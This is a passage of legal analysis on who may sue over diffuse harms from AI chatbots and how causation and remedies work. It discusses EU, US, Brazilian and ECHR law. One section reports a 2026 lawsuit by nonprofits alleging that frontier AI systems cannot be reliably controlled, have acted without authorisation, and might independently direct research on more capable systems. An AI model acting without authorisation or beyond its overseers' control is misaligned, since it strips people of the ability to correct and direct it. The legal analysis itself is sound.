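But the claim that EU law concentrates on illegal content does not fit the text of the DSA. Three of the four groups of risks in Article 34 can involve lawful material. Under the preamble, companies should consider information that is "not illegal, but contributes to the systemic risks". Lund supports the claim in a footnote by citing the explanatory memorandum to the Commission's 2020 proposal, but the law the EU adopted in 2022 expressly requires companies to examine their recommendation algorithms.

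Enforcement has also progressed since the analysis appeared in April 2026. In November, the Commission preliminarily found that the "rabbit hole effect" of TikTok's recommendations breached the DSA (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*). Someone who watches a few videos about sadness or weight loss may be shown more and more of them. Each video may be lawful, but the alleged harm comes from repetition. TikTok disputes the findings. If the Commission confirms them, it will have enforced the DSA against the kind of gradual effect that Lund says is difficult to address.

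Lund's account of the AI Act needs a similar correction. In another footnote, Lund states that the duties for general-purpose models "do not address behavioural influence on users". The Code's section on harmful manipulation does address it, at least for the most capable models and the most serious cases. Lund is right that Article 5 of the Act, which prohibits some manipulation, leaves slight effects on many people largely untouched.

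The argument is stronger about enforcement. Lund concedes in the same footnote about the DSA that the law recognises risks to civic discourse, and says the weakness lies in "enforceability and justiciability", meaning how far regulators and courts can act on those risks. The TikTok findings support this narrower claim in one respect, because they concern mental health, which doctors know how to assess, whereas nobody has set a level at which a narrowing of public debate becomes a breach.

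Article 34 also leaves a gap when several companies cause a loss together, because each company has to assess only the risks of its own service and nobody has to assess the combined risk. Suppose five chatbots each supply a fifth of a country's answers about politics and all draw on the same three newspapers. Each company could report only a modest effect on media pluralism, yet the country might lose most of its local news. The knowledge collapse that Acemoglu and colleagues model could happen this way.

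Lund also overstates the evidence of harm. One experiment in the analysis, by Bond and colleagues (2012), found that Facebook messages encouraging people to vote slightly increased turnout in a group of 61 million people. This shows that a platform can influence a population, but not that the influence damaged democracy.

Lund does not ask for new legislation. Kommerskollegium recommends using the existing laws more fully, with better access to data and stronger supervision. That conclusion is sensible and fits the texts better than the claim of a blind spot does.

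### Why a duty to assess a risk is not a right to be free of it

Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA protect civic discourse by requiring companies to look for risks to it and take reasonable steps against them. They do not guarantee that the harm will not happen, so they do not give anyone a right to healthy civic discourse.

Suppose a chatbot answers ten million questions about an election. Before the campaign, its maker tests a sample and finds that 6% of answers misstate a party's policy. The maker does everything it reasonably can to improve the chatbot, and the rate falls to 2%. The chatbot still gives 200,000 wrong answers, but its maker may have done everything the law requires. Now suppose a rival of the same size never tests its chatbot, which is wrong only 1% of the time. The rival has broken the law even though its users are better informed.

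The Temu decision shows the same distinction. The company's breach was its inadequate assessment, and the Commission did not have to trace an injury to a particular customer. That makes the duty useful for diffuse harms, where such proof is often impossible. But the fine does not compensate anyone who bought a dangerous product. To get compensation, a customer would have to show a loss and connect it to a breach. That would be very hard for a voter who complained that public debate had become worse.

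A company can also describe a risk every year without doing much about it. According to the Commission's preliminary findings, Meta identified the risk of scam advertisements, but that risk remained largely unchanged through the company's first four annual reports. Article 35 exists to address this problem by giving the Commission grounds to demand better measures. Those measures need only be "reasonable" and "proportionate", so some harm can continue. This allowance is necessary because the only certain way to prevent a chatbot from misinforming voters would be to stop it from discussing politics, which would also deprive people of accurate answers.

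A duty can be useful even if no individual has a matching right. Although diners cannot demand a world without food poisoning, food inspectors can close a filthy kitchen before anyone falls ill. Smuha proposes similar public oversight for AI, with mandatory impact assessments that the public can comment on. Whether such a system works depends on what the inspectors look for and how often they act.

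### Why American law leaves less room

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects much false speech. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a Californian water board, falsely claimed to have won the Medal of Honor, the country's highest military decoration. Congress had made such lies a crime, partly to protect the reputation of military medals, but the Supreme Court struck down the law in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). Four of the six justices in the majority said that falsity alone does not remove constitutional protection. They distinguished this law from laws against fraud, defamation and other falsehoods that cause a "legally cognizable harm".

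Some of those harms are public. Perjury is a crime because it damages the courts, and in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018) the Supreme Court said states may prohibit messages intended to mislead people about how to vote. A legislature might therefore be able to regulate a chatbot that told voters the wrong polling day. A general interest in a well-informed public is much less likely to justify a restriction, particularly on political speech. In October 2024, for example, a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive election material, including AI-generated fakes.

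American law was once more willing to consider the audience's interests. In *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969), the Supreme Court allowed the government to make broadcasters cover public issues fairly, because there were too few radio frequencies for everyone to have one. The internet has no such shortage. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the majority wrote that a state may not change how platforms select posts merely to achieve a better balance of views, and warned against governments pursuing their "own conception of speech nirvana". The majority did not address algorithms that respond only to users' behaviour.

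Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's replies are speech in this sense. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a Character.AI chatbot's replies were protected. Even if other judges agree, the companies could argue that their users have a right to receive the information.

The American caution is reasonable because a government with the power to correct public debate could use it against its critics. The European Court of Human Rights had the same concern in *Bradshaw*. But this caution may also leave companies free to distort public knowledge in ways that no fraud or defamation law covers.

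Even a duty to assess risks can fail in an American court. California required online businesses to report on whether their services might expose children to harmful content and to plan how to reduce that risk. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies give opinions about lawful speech and pushed them to censor it. A state that copied Article 34's rules on civic discourse would face the same objection and would probably find it harder to answer, because courts protect political speech most strongly and the state could not rely on its interest in protecting children.

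## Who is entitled to bring the claim

A protected interest is of little use if nobody may enforce it. Suppose a law forbids polluting a river but lets only riverside landowners sue, and the factory that pollutes the river owns all the land beside it. The factory can keep breaking the law because nobody else is entitled to sue.

Public authorities fill part of this gap. The European Commission can enforce the DSA's duties, and American attorneys general can sue over public nuisances. But officials may lack staff or have other priorities. If they don't act, anyone else who wants to sue needs standing, and the rules for it vary widely between legal systems. American federal courts require an injury to the claimant, while European and Brazilian law lets some organisations sue without having been injured themselves.

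### Concrete injury in the US federal courts

Article III of the US Constitution limits federal courts to deciding "cases" and "controversies". The Supreme Court takes this to mean that a claimant needs an injury that is concrete (real, though not necessarily physical or financial) and particular (it affects the claimant personally). The injury must also be traceable to the defendant's conduct, and a court must be able to provide some remedy for it.

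The U.S. Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) shows how much the requirement of a "concrete" harm can exclude. TransUnion, a credit agency, sold a service that flagged people whose names matched a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. The service compared only first and last names, so it flagged many innocent people. Sergio Ramirez found out when a car dealer refused to sell him a car. He sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts in their files, relying mainly on a federal statute that requires credit agencies to take reasonable steps to ensure accuracy.

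In TransUnion v. Ramirez, a class of 8,185 people sued over alerts in their credit files that wrongly marked them as possible terrorists or other serious criminals. The US Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that only 1,853 of them had standing for their main claim, that TransUnion had not used reasonable procedures to keep the files accurate. TransUnion had sent reports about those people to third parties, and telling a lender that someone may be a terrorist resembles defamation, which courts have long treated as an injury. It had sent no such reports about the other 6,332 during the period the case covered, and the majority compared their files to a defamatory letter that the writer leaves in a desk drawer. The 6,332 argued that TransUnion might have sent out the alerts at any time, but the majority held that a risk of future harm is not enough on its own for damages. It may be enough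 for an order preventing the harm, if the risk is imminent and substantial.

The class also complained about the format of letters that TransUnion had sent them. Only Ramirez had standing for that complaint, because there was no evidence that anyone else had even opened the letters.

Congress had given all 8,185 people a right to accurate files and a right to sue, but these rights did not by themselves give everyone standing. As the U.S. Supreme Court put it, "an injury in law is not an injury in fact". Congress therefore cannot solve the standing problem for diffuse AI harms just by passing a statute. Suppose a statute entitled every user of a manipulative chatbot to $500. Marta, whose views on defence shifted slightly after a year of flattery, would have a legal right to the money. A federal court would still ask what harm she had suffered and whether it resembled one that courts traditionally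 recognise, and a five-point change of opinion does not closely resemble any of them. A student who could prove that a tutoring chatbot had made her fail an exam would have a much stronger claim to standing.

### When everyone has lost the same thing

Sharing an injury with millions of other people does not by itself prevent a claim. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Federal Election Com'n v. Akins* (1998), a group of voters wanted to know who funded AIPAC, a pro-Israel lobbying organisation, and believed that election law required it to publish its donors because it had spent money on campaigns. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces that law, disagreed, so the voters sued. The FEC objected that their complaint was a "generalized grievance", since every other voter lacked the same information.

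Six of the nine justices sided with the voters on standing. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote that courts usually reject generalised grievances when the harm is abstract as well as widely shared, as with a citizen's concern that others should obey the law. Widely shared harms are often abstract, but not always. Victims of a mass accident, for example, can still sue however many of them there are. These voters lacked particular information they would have used to judge candidates, and they relied on a statute meant to provide it. In 1974 the court had turned away a taxpayer who wanted details of the CIA's spending, but he relied on a general clause of the Constitution, not on a statute of this kind.

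Justice Antonin Scalia dissented. He thought the two cases were indistinguishable and that a complaint which all citizens share equally belongs in politics.

*Akins* would help with some diffuse harms if Congress first created a right to information. *Informational Standing* (Sunstein, 1999) describes disclosure rules as an alternative to direct commands. Suppose Congress required AI companies to publish tests of how accurately their chatbots answer questions about candidates, and an agency wrongly excused one company. A voter could argue that the missing results were a concrete injury. Winning would get the voter a test report, but the chatbot might keep making the same mistakes.

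*TransUnion* has made even this less certain. Mondaq's *Supreme Court Rules Injury at Law Insufficiently Concrete* quotes the majority's holding that missing information must cause "adverse effects" before anyone can sue over it. Voters can probably still meet that condition. The D.C. Circuit (2022), a federal appeal court, applied *Akins* after *TransUnion* to people who wanted details of a political group's spending in coordination with Hillary Clinton's campaign, and called their loss a "quintessential informational injury". Someone who wanted an AI company's test results out of curiosity would probably not meet the condition.

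States can establish standing more easily. *What's Left Standing* (2007) describes how the Supreme Court let Massachusetts sue over the federal government's failure to regulate greenhouse gases. The court relied on *Akins* to hold that sharing the risks of climate change with others did not weaken the state's interest, and it gave states "special solicitude". Massachusetts also stood to lose some of its own coastline. A state that complained about the quality of public debate would have no loss as tangible, although it might show that its schools or hospitals had spent more money.

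### Reasons for strict standing, and replies

The majority in *TransUnion* defended its rule by arguing that suits by unharmed people to enforce federal law would violate the separation of powers (Jackson & Campbell, *SCOTUS Opinion*). Congress makes the law, and the executive decides how to enforce it, given its limited resources and other priorities. If Congress could let anyone sue over any violation, private claimants and judges would take over part of the executive's job.

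Allowing people to sue when they are merely concerned also raises practical worries. A campaigner who has not been harmed may care more about publicity than about the people affected, may present weak evidence, and may set a bad precedent that binds those who were hurt. Companies could face suits from every group that disliked a product. If a school's chatbot makes pupils worse at writing but helps those with dyslexia, an outsider who wants to ban it has no particular reason to consider the pupils it helps.

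Justice Elena Kagan objected in dissent that the *TransUnion* majority had turned standing into a "tool of judicial aggrandizement". Her point has force when Congress has already decided that an injury deserves a remedy, because a court that refuses to hear the claim overrides an elected legislature while professing judicial modesty. The executive can also neglect a law for years. If a diffuse harm then has no better claimant than a concerned campaigner, a court that turns the campaigner away leaves nobody to enforce the law.

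According to the Federalist Society, Justice Clarence Thomas's dissent in *TransUnion* drew on the history of suits over private rights. In his view, someone whose private right has been violated can sue without proving further damage, but someone suing over a duty owed to the whole community must prove such damage. This approach would have allowed all 8,185 people in the case to sue, since the agency owed each of them a duty to handle their file with care. But any duty to keep public knowledge reliable would be owed to the community, so a claimant would still have to prove a personal loss.

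Concern about unsuitable claimants justifies selecting claimants carefully, but not necessarily by requiring a personal injury. A legal system can instead allow claims by organisations that are independent, experienced and able to represent the people affected. Europe and Brazil have both moved towards this approach.

### An association that could sue when its members could not

In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), four women over 75 and an association of more than 2,000 older women complained to the European Court of Human Rights that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change. Heatwaves are especially dangerous to older people. The court normally accepts complaints only from victims of a violation and does not allow an *actio popularis*, a suit that any member of the public can bring in the general interest.

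The court set different tests for the individuals and the association. An individual had to be intensely exposed to the effects of climate change and have a pressing need for protection. The threshold was especially high because almost everyone is exposed to some degree. None of the four women met it, so the court declared their complaints inadmissible.

The association had to show that it existed lawfully, that its purposes included defending people's human rights against climate change, and that it was genuinely able to represent those affected. It did not have to show that any of its members would have been entitled to bring the claim individually. The association met these requirements, and the court found that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life, which it held to include protection from serious effects of climate change on health and quality of life.

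The association acquired standing even though its members had none, which can look like a trick. The court explained that climate change calls for collective action and that its worst effects will fall on people who cannot yet take part in politics. Judge Tim Eicke objected in a partial dissent that the majority had created the kind of public-interest suit it claimed to exclude. *Climate change litigation and the boundaries of victim Status in ECHR law* makes the opposite criticism, that the ruling effectively shuts out individual victims.

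An association probably could not use the same route for diffuse AI harms. In January 2025 the court decided *Cannavacciuolo v. Italy*, about decades of illegal waste dumping in an area of Campania with around 2.9 million inhabitants. ClientEarth's *Victim or not* points out that the court gave standing to individuals and dismissed the associations' complaints, the reverse of the Swiss result. The court treated the special rule for associations as limited to climate change cases.

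Supporters of an AI claim could answer that knowledge collapse, as Acemoglu and colleagues model it, is like climate change in that it has many contributors and mostly harms people who come later. But in the Swiss case the court could rely on decades of climate science and on international agreements. Nobody has comparable evidence that AI is making a whole society less knowledgeable. The association would also have to find a Convention right that the loss violates, and it could sue only a government.

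### Consumer organisations under EU law

Within the EU, the Representative Actions Directive of 2020 offers a more practical route, because it lets "qualified entities" sue businesses that break any of the EU laws listed in its annex. Member states designate these entities, usually consumer organisations or public bodies, and have had to apply the directive since June 2023. The annex includes the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive and the General Data Protection Regulation, and the EU has since added the DSA and the AI Act.

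A qualified entity can ask for an injunction or a redress order. An injunction stops an unlawful practice, and the entity does not have to prove that any consumer lost anything or that the company was careless. A redress order gives consumers a remedy such as compensation, a refund or a repair, so it does depend on what they lost. Each member state decides whether consumers must opt in to a claim for redress or are included unless they opt out, but consumers who live in another country must always opt in.

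To sue in another member state, an organisation must be non-profit, independent of business interests and open about its funding, and must have spent at least twelve months publicly protecting consumers. These conditions address much of the worry about unsuitable claimants, but money remains a problem, since a consumer organisation may hesitate to sue a company that can afford years of litigation.

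The injunction suits small, scattered effects. If flattery unlawfully kept a million people on a chatbot for longer than they wanted, a consumer organisation could try to stop it without finding a user who had lost money. But although the directive lets the organisation sue, it does not change the other legal requirements. An organisation that relied on Article 5 of the AI Act would still have to show that significant harm was at least reasonably likely. The directive also covers people only as consumers, which leaves out a surgeon who loses skill through using a hospital's AI tool.

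An early German case shows that having standing does not guarantee success. In 2025 a consumer organisation in North Rhine-Westphalia asked a court in Cologne to stop Meta from training AI on public posts from Facebook and Instagram. The court accepted that the organisation could bring the claim but refused the injunction because it considered the training lawful on a preliminary assessment.

### Brazil's law of diffuse interests

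Brazil has gone further by writing diffuse interests into its Consumer Defence Code. Article 81 of the code, which dates from 1990, defines three kinds of interest that someone can defend collectively:

| Interest | Who holds it | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Diffuse | People whom nobody can list, linked only by circumstances, with no separate shares | A company falsely tells the whole country that its chatbot never makes mistakes |
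| Collective | A group whose members have a legal relationship with each other or with the defendant, again with no separate shares | An AI tutor that promised its subscribers hints starts giving them answers |
| Homogeneous individual | People with separate losses that have a common origin | The same service overcharges each subscriber by ten reais |

The important difference is whether the interest can be divided. The tutoring company can refund one subscriber and not the next, but it cannot restore the hints for one subscriber without changing what it offers the others under the same contract. A single event can affect all three kinds of interest.

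The same claimants may sue for each kind. Article 82 names public prosecutors, the federal, state and municipal governments, public bodies that defend consumers, and associations at least a year old whose purposes include consumer protection. A judge can waive the one-year requirement if the scale or nature of the damage justifies it. Another statute adds public defenders, who normally represent people too poor to pay a lawyer. An individual consumer can sue over a personal loss but cannot bring the collective claim.

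How compensation works depends on the kind of interest. Money awarded for damage to a diffuse interest goes into a public fund. With homogeneous individual interests, the court first decides whether the company is liable, and each victim then proves a personal loss. That works for overcharged subscribers, who have receipts, but it would not help patients who know only that they might be among those whose tumours a deskilled doctor missed.

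If a claim over a diffuse or collective interest fails because the evidence was insufficient, the code also lets any entitled claimant bring it again with new evidence. A company that wins on this ground may therefore face the same claim again. The rule suits a young science, because a prosecutor who could not prove in 2026 that a chatbot damaged children's learning could try again after better experiments.

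Brazilian organisations have used this system against AI. In 2018 the consumer institute Idec sued ViaQuatro, which runs a São Paulo metro line, over cameras that detected passengers' faces and estimated their age, sex and emotions for advertisers. No passenger had to show an injury. In 2021 a court ordered ViaQuatro to pay 100,000 reais for collective moral damage, a Brazilian category that covers non-financial harm to a community. An appeal court later raised the sum to 500,000. In October 2024 the Collective Defence Institute sued Meta, TikTok and Kwai for a total of 3 billion reais, alleging that they had failed to prevent compulsive use by minors.

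Brazil has therefore largely settled who may sue, but Article 81 does not determine what people are protected from. The metro cameras raised familiar questions about privacy and consumers' right to information. A prosecutor who sued because chatbots were making Brazilians' opinions more alike would have standing, but would still have to identify a law that the chatbots' makers had broken.

### Four nonprofits against five AI developers

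On 12 November 2026, four American nonprofits sought to act for the public by suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a California state court. The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* alleges that the companies cannot reliably control their most advanced systems, that some systems have already acted without authorisation, and that continued development could be catastrophic.

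The nonprofits want an order stopping the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best at the time of filing. They also want to stop AI systems from independently conducting or directing research into more capable systems, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026).

The choice of court affects who can sue, because Article III's standing requirements do not bind state courts. Until 2004, California's Unfair Competition Law let anyone sue on behalf of the general public. Some lawyers used this to accuse small businesses, such as car repair shops, of trivial violations and then demand money to settle. Voters responded by passing Proposition 64, which requires a private claimant to have suffered an injury in fact and "lost money or property" as a result of the unfair competition. Public officials such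 as the state's Attorney General are exempt from this requirement.

A nonprofit that sells nothing and buys nothing from the defendant can still meet the standing requirement by spending its own resources in response to the defendant's conduct. In the leading case, *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), an association of doctors objected to a health insurer's policy on referring patients to doctors outside its network. The association's staff had spent at least 200 hours investigating the policy and advising doctors how to respond. California's Supreme Court held that this was enough, since the association could have used the time for other work. But the court required that the organisation have a genuine mission that existed before the dispute, that the practice threaten that mission, and that the resources not be spent on preparing or conducting the lawsuit.

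A literacy charity could probably sue a chatbot maker that misled schools if the charity took $20,000 from its reading lessons to help teachers deal with the chatbot. It could not sue if it had instead spent that money on lawyers to draft the complaint.

The nonprofits appear to be relying on this rule. They allege that advances in AI forced them to redirect resources from planned work (Dino, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies*). EconoTimes attributes the shift specifically to Irreplaceable. If only one of the four qualifies, the suit could continue with that one, but each faces questions about what it spent and why. An organisation with a wider mission can point to projects it dropped. The Alliance for Secure AI may find this harder because it exists to deal with the dangers of AI, so the companies could argue that it spent its budget as intended.

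The companies could also argue that the spending did not result from anything unlawful. A nonprofit might have begun to work on AI because its staff had read alarming forecasts, or because of the conduct of only one of the five companies. The *Aetna* doctors were responding to one insurer's specific policy, whereas "advancing AI capabilities" is a much broader cause.

In federal court, the nonprofits would probably have failed already. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a challenge by doctors and medical associations to the rules on an abortion drug. The associations had spent money on studies and public campaigns opposing the rules, but the court held that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing". The federal rule will matter to parents from eight states who sued Google in Texas on 1 December 2026. They are not seeking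 damages, only an order to "eliminate" Google's Gemini AI from its education products, according to News 12's *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools* (2026). Article III still applies to such a claim, so they will have to show that their own children face a concrete harm.

Under the California rule, a claimant with standing can ask for an order that protects the general public, even if the order is out of proportion to what the claimant lost. A nonprofit that lost a few hundred hours of staff time could therefore ask a court to halt the development of advanced AI. Critics of loose standing would say that Proposition 64 was meant to stop exactly this kind of suit, brought by parties who are merely concerned. The nonprofits can reply that the rule determines only who may bring a claim, and that a judge can still reject the claim or grant a much narrower order.

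Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the nonprofits' complaint treats the companies' conduct as a public nuisance. A private claimant in California can normally sue over a public nuisance only after suffering a special injury, different in kind from the public's. The nonprofits may hope to avoid that requirement by using the Unfair Competition Law, which lets claimants rely on violations of other laws, and the companies are likely to object. Bot Mutiny reports that, as of 13 November, no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response.

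Even if the suit fails, other organisations could use the same route for less dramatic harms. A teachers' association might show that its staff had spent 300 hours helping schools redesign exams after a company made allegedly false claims about how its chatbot affected learning. That would probably give it standing to seek an order benefiting every pupil in the state. It would then have to prove that the claims were false and that they, rather than pupils' general enthusiasm for chatbots, had caused the extra work.

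## Proving the cause and finding a remedy

A claimant with standing still has to show that the defendant caused the loss. Most civil courts ask whether this is more likely than not, which means a probability above 50%. When a product slightly raises a risk that many people already face, almost none of them can meet that test, however much harm the product does in total.

### Why individual claims fail

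Suppose 10 million adults use a chatbot for a year, and it makes them 1.05 times as likely to become depressed during that year. If 2% of them, or 200,000, would have become depressed without it, then 210,000 do with it, so the chatbot has caused 10,000 cases. But the chance that it caused any particular one of the 210,000 cases is only one in 21, or just under 5%.

Researchers call the figure of 1.05 the relative risk, or R. The chance that the product caused any one case is:

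(R − 1) / R

This comes to 33% if R is 1.5 and exactly 50% if R is 2, so a claimant with no other evidence needs an R above 2. The number of users doesn't affect this percentage. With 100 million users, the chatbot would cause 100,000 cases, and each depressed user's chance of being one of them would still be under 5%.

English judges call this the "doubles the risk" test, and Lord Phillips traces its history in the UK Supreme Court's *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011). In a 2002 case, women who had developed blood clots while taking a newer contraceptive pill could win only if it carried at least twice the risk of the older pill. The judge found that it carried about 1.7 times the risk, so they lost. At that level, the switch to the newer pill would account for about 41 of every 100 clots among its users, but the manufacturers paid for none. At 2.5 times the risk, the switch would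 have accounted for 60, and the manufacturers could have had to pay for all 100. Lord Phillips accepted that the standard of proof can produce "capricious results".

An alternative is to pay everyone in proportion to the probability that the negligence caused their harm. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, rejected this in an English case about a boy of 13 who fell out of a tree and injured his hip. A hospital negligently took five days to diagnose the injury, and there was a 25% chance that prompt treatment would have prevented a permanent disability. The trial judge awarded him a quarter of the full damages, but the Lords gave him nothing for the disability because the fall had probably made it inevitable. The same rule would apply to patients whose doctors may have missed a tumour through loss of skill.

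### What the formula assumes

The formula works only if R measures cause and effect. If lonely people are more likely both to use chatbots and to become depressed, some of the 10,000 extra cases would have happened anyway.

It also assumes that the product never prevents the loss. Suppose the chatbot causes 30,000 cases of depression and prevents 20,000 others. The total is still 210,000, and R is still 1.05, but the chatbot caused about 14% of the cases.

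Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011) warn in *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, a chapter written for American judges, that the calculation can also mislead when an exposure makes people ill sooner than they otherwise would have been. If a chatbot causes 1,000 people to become depressed three years early, a study that counts cases after ten years may find no increase. Schachtman Law's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015) argues that this does not defeat the method, because researchers can calculate the relative risk separately for different periods after first exposure. To do so, they would need to know when each person fell ill.

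Finally, the formula uses the average risk across all users. Suppose all the extra depression occurs among 100,000 people who talk to the chatbot for several hours a day. About 2,000 of them would have become depressed anyway, and the chatbot causes another 10,000 cases. For this group R is 6, and the chance that the chatbot caused a particular case is 83%. Heavy users could therefore win claims that look hopeless based on the average for all users. Finding out who is most affected may help a claimant's lawyer more than a larger study of the whole population.

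None of this arithmetic works for a loss that comes in degrees. If a chatbot makes every student learn slightly less, it has harmed all of them, but it is hard to show how much any one of them would have learned without it.

### Three ways round the problem

Courts have sometimes relaxed the rules when strict proof was impossible. Judith Sindell's mother took DES, a drug meant to prevent miscarriage, while pregnant with her. Sindell later developed a tumour and blamed the drug, but about 200 companies had made it and she could not tell whose pills her mother had taken. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California held by four votes to three that she could sue the makers of a "substantial share" of the DES her mother might have taken. Each would pay in proportion to its market share unless it could prove that it had not made the pills. A company with 30% of the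 market would pay $300,000 of a $1 million award.

The majority reasoned that, over many cases, each company would pay for roughly the harm its own pills had done. Justice Frank Richardson objected in dissent that a company might have to pay even though it had probably played no part in the claimant's injury. The court later held that a single company's 10% of the market was not a substantial share.

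Market-share liability deals only with which company made the product. Sindell still had to prove that DES had caused her injuries. The rule also depended on all the companies using an identical formula, which made their pills equally dangerous.

The House of Lords adopted a different rule in *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd and Others* (2002), a case about men who had developed mesothelioma, a fatal cancer, after several employers had wrongly exposed them to asbestos. Scientists could not show whose asbestos had caused the disease. The judges held that it was enough for an employer to have materially increased the risk. In *Barker v. Corus UK Ltd* (2006), the House of Lords limited each employer's liability to its share of the risk. Parliament reversed that limit for mesothelioma within months, so a victim can now recover full damages from any one of the employers responsible.

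This can help a claimant when the formula gives a low probability of causation. Enid Costello's work at a factory raised her risk of mesothelioma from 24 to about 28 in a million, an increase of 18%. The formula gives only a 15% chance that the factory caused her cancer, but her daughter won in *Sienkiewicz*.

Lord Hoffmann said in *Barker* that the rule applies only when the competing causes work in the same way, so he would not have applied it to lung cancer that either asbestos or smoking might have caused. The House of Lords had earlier refused to relax the usual rules on proving causation for a premature baby who went blind, because a hospital's negligent use of oxygen was only one of five possible causes.

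The third approach comes from climate litigation. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer and mountain guide, sued the German energy company RWE in 2015 because he feared that a melting glacier would make a lake overflow and flood his house. By the time of the 2025 judgment, he attributed 0.38% of the world's industrial carbon dioxide emissions to RWE and wanted it to pay roughly €17,000, the same share of the cost of protecting his property, according to Columbia Law School's *What Lliuya v. RWE Means for Climate Change Loss and Damage Claims*.

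The Higher Regional Court in Hamm rejected RWE's argument that its share of emissions was too small to matter. It did so because it compared RWE with other emitters instead of with the global total. The largest single emitter was responsible for less than 3.6% of that total, and RWE ranked 23rd in the list Lliuya relied on. The court also held that German permits for RWE's power stations did not oblige Lliuya to put up with a danger to his home.

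Lliuya still lost, because court-appointed experts put the risk of a flood reaching his house at 1% over 30 years, which the judges considered too low to count as an imminent threat. RWE's *Hamm Higher Regional Court rejects Peruvian plaintiff's appeal as unfounded* (2025) stresses that the court therefore had no reason to investigate whether the company's emissions had contributed to the danger. The judges accepted that proportional responsibility was legally possible, assuming Lliuya's account of the facts was true, but nobody has yet proved such a case.

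### Which approach could work for AI

Market-share liability is a poor fit for chatbots because a student usually knows which one she used, and the company may have a record of every conversation. Chatbots also aren't interchangeable. Bastani and colleagues tested two versions in Turkey that ran on the same underlying model, but only one lowered exam scores. The rule might help where nobody can tell which model wrote a flood of false articles, but even then the models could differ greatly in how often they produce falsehoods.

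The *Fairchild* rule might help someone who used several equally flattering chatbots, if their makers had all broken a duty to her. It would not help most people with depression, because depression can also follow from losing a job or a partner, and those causes work differently from a chatbot. Their cases would look more like the blind baby's.

The approach in *Lliuya* needs a common unit. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect whoever emits it, so emissions are a fair measure of responsibility. A conversation with a chatbot may strengthen a false belief or, as Costello and colleagues found with conspiracy theories, weaken it, so a company with 40% of all conversations might be responsible for 70% of the damage to public knowledge, or for none. *Lliuya* also relied on a threat to property, and nobody owns public knowledge.

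Industrial deafness is a better model for deskilling. Noise damages hearing gradually, and more noise does more damage. The UK Supreme Court describes such conditions as divisible, and English courts make each employer pay only for its own share of the damage, even if the court has to estimate that share roughly. If a surgeon's unaided results worsened over six years of using one company's AI tool and two years of using a similar tool from another, a judge could hold the first company responsible for three-quarters of the loss. The surgeon would still have to prove that the tools, rather than age or fewer operations, had caused the decline, and that the companies had done something wrong.

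Developers, platforms and users often contribute to a harm at different points. One company trains a model, another builds a homework app on it, a school recommends the app, and a pupil asks it for answers instead of explanations. None of the three approaches was designed for harms with several contributors. Ordinary rules on shared fault fit better, because a judge can ask what each party could have done to prevent the loss. The app's maker, for example, could have designed it to give hints instead of answers.

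A state that sues over a public nuisance avoids most of these difficulties when the loss is an illness spread over a population, because it can rely on statistics about the whole population, as New Mexico did against Meta. *Scientific causation in populational health cases* (Bressler, 2024) proposes a similar use of population-level evidence for non-infectious diseases. The plaintiff must still show that R is really above 1, and a small effect is hard to distinguish from a flaw in the study.

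### How small a loss can be

In the *Austrian Post* case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a breach of the General Data Protection Regulation does not by itself entitle anyone to compensation. The claimant must prove some damage and show that the breach caused it, but the damage need not be serious. Austria's postal service had used an algorithm to estimate which political parties people were likely to favour. It had linked one man to a party he did not support, and he asked for €1,000, saying that this had upset him and damaged his trust in the company. The company had not passed the estimate to anyone else.

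Germany's Federal Court of Justice went further in November 2024, holding that losing control of personal data, even briefly, can itself be damage. A claimant does not have to show that anyone misused the data or that the loss caused fear or distress. In the case before the court, strangers had used a Facebook search function to collect data about some 533 million users, and the data later appeared online. The court suggested that about €100 might be appropriate compensation in such a case.

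If 10 million people could each claim €100, the total would be €1 billion, so even tiny losses can matter to a company. Marta could benefit from such a claim if the chatbot had unlawfully used her earlier conversations to tailor its flattery. But the money would compensate her for losing control of her data, and she would receive the same amount even if the flattery had not changed her opinions. She would get nothing if the company had handled her data lawfully.

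### What the EU's new product rules count as damage

The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Someone whom a defective product injures does not have to prove that its maker was careless. The directive covers:

- death and personal injury, including "medically recognised damage to psychological health";
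- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work;
- the destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use for work.

The new directive drops the previous one's exclusion of property damage below €500, but it does not cover a lost skill, a changed opinion or a less varied press. A student who learned less would have no claim, while a teenager whom a defective companion app made clinically depressed might.

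The directive also makes proof easier. If the technology is so complex that a claimant faces excessive difficulty proving causation, a court must presume the causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely, though the company can rebut this. That could help someone who cannot see inside a model, but not a user for whom the chance of a causal link is only one in 21, because such a link is not likely. If a model's developer and an app's maker are both liable for the same damage, the victim can recover all of it from either.

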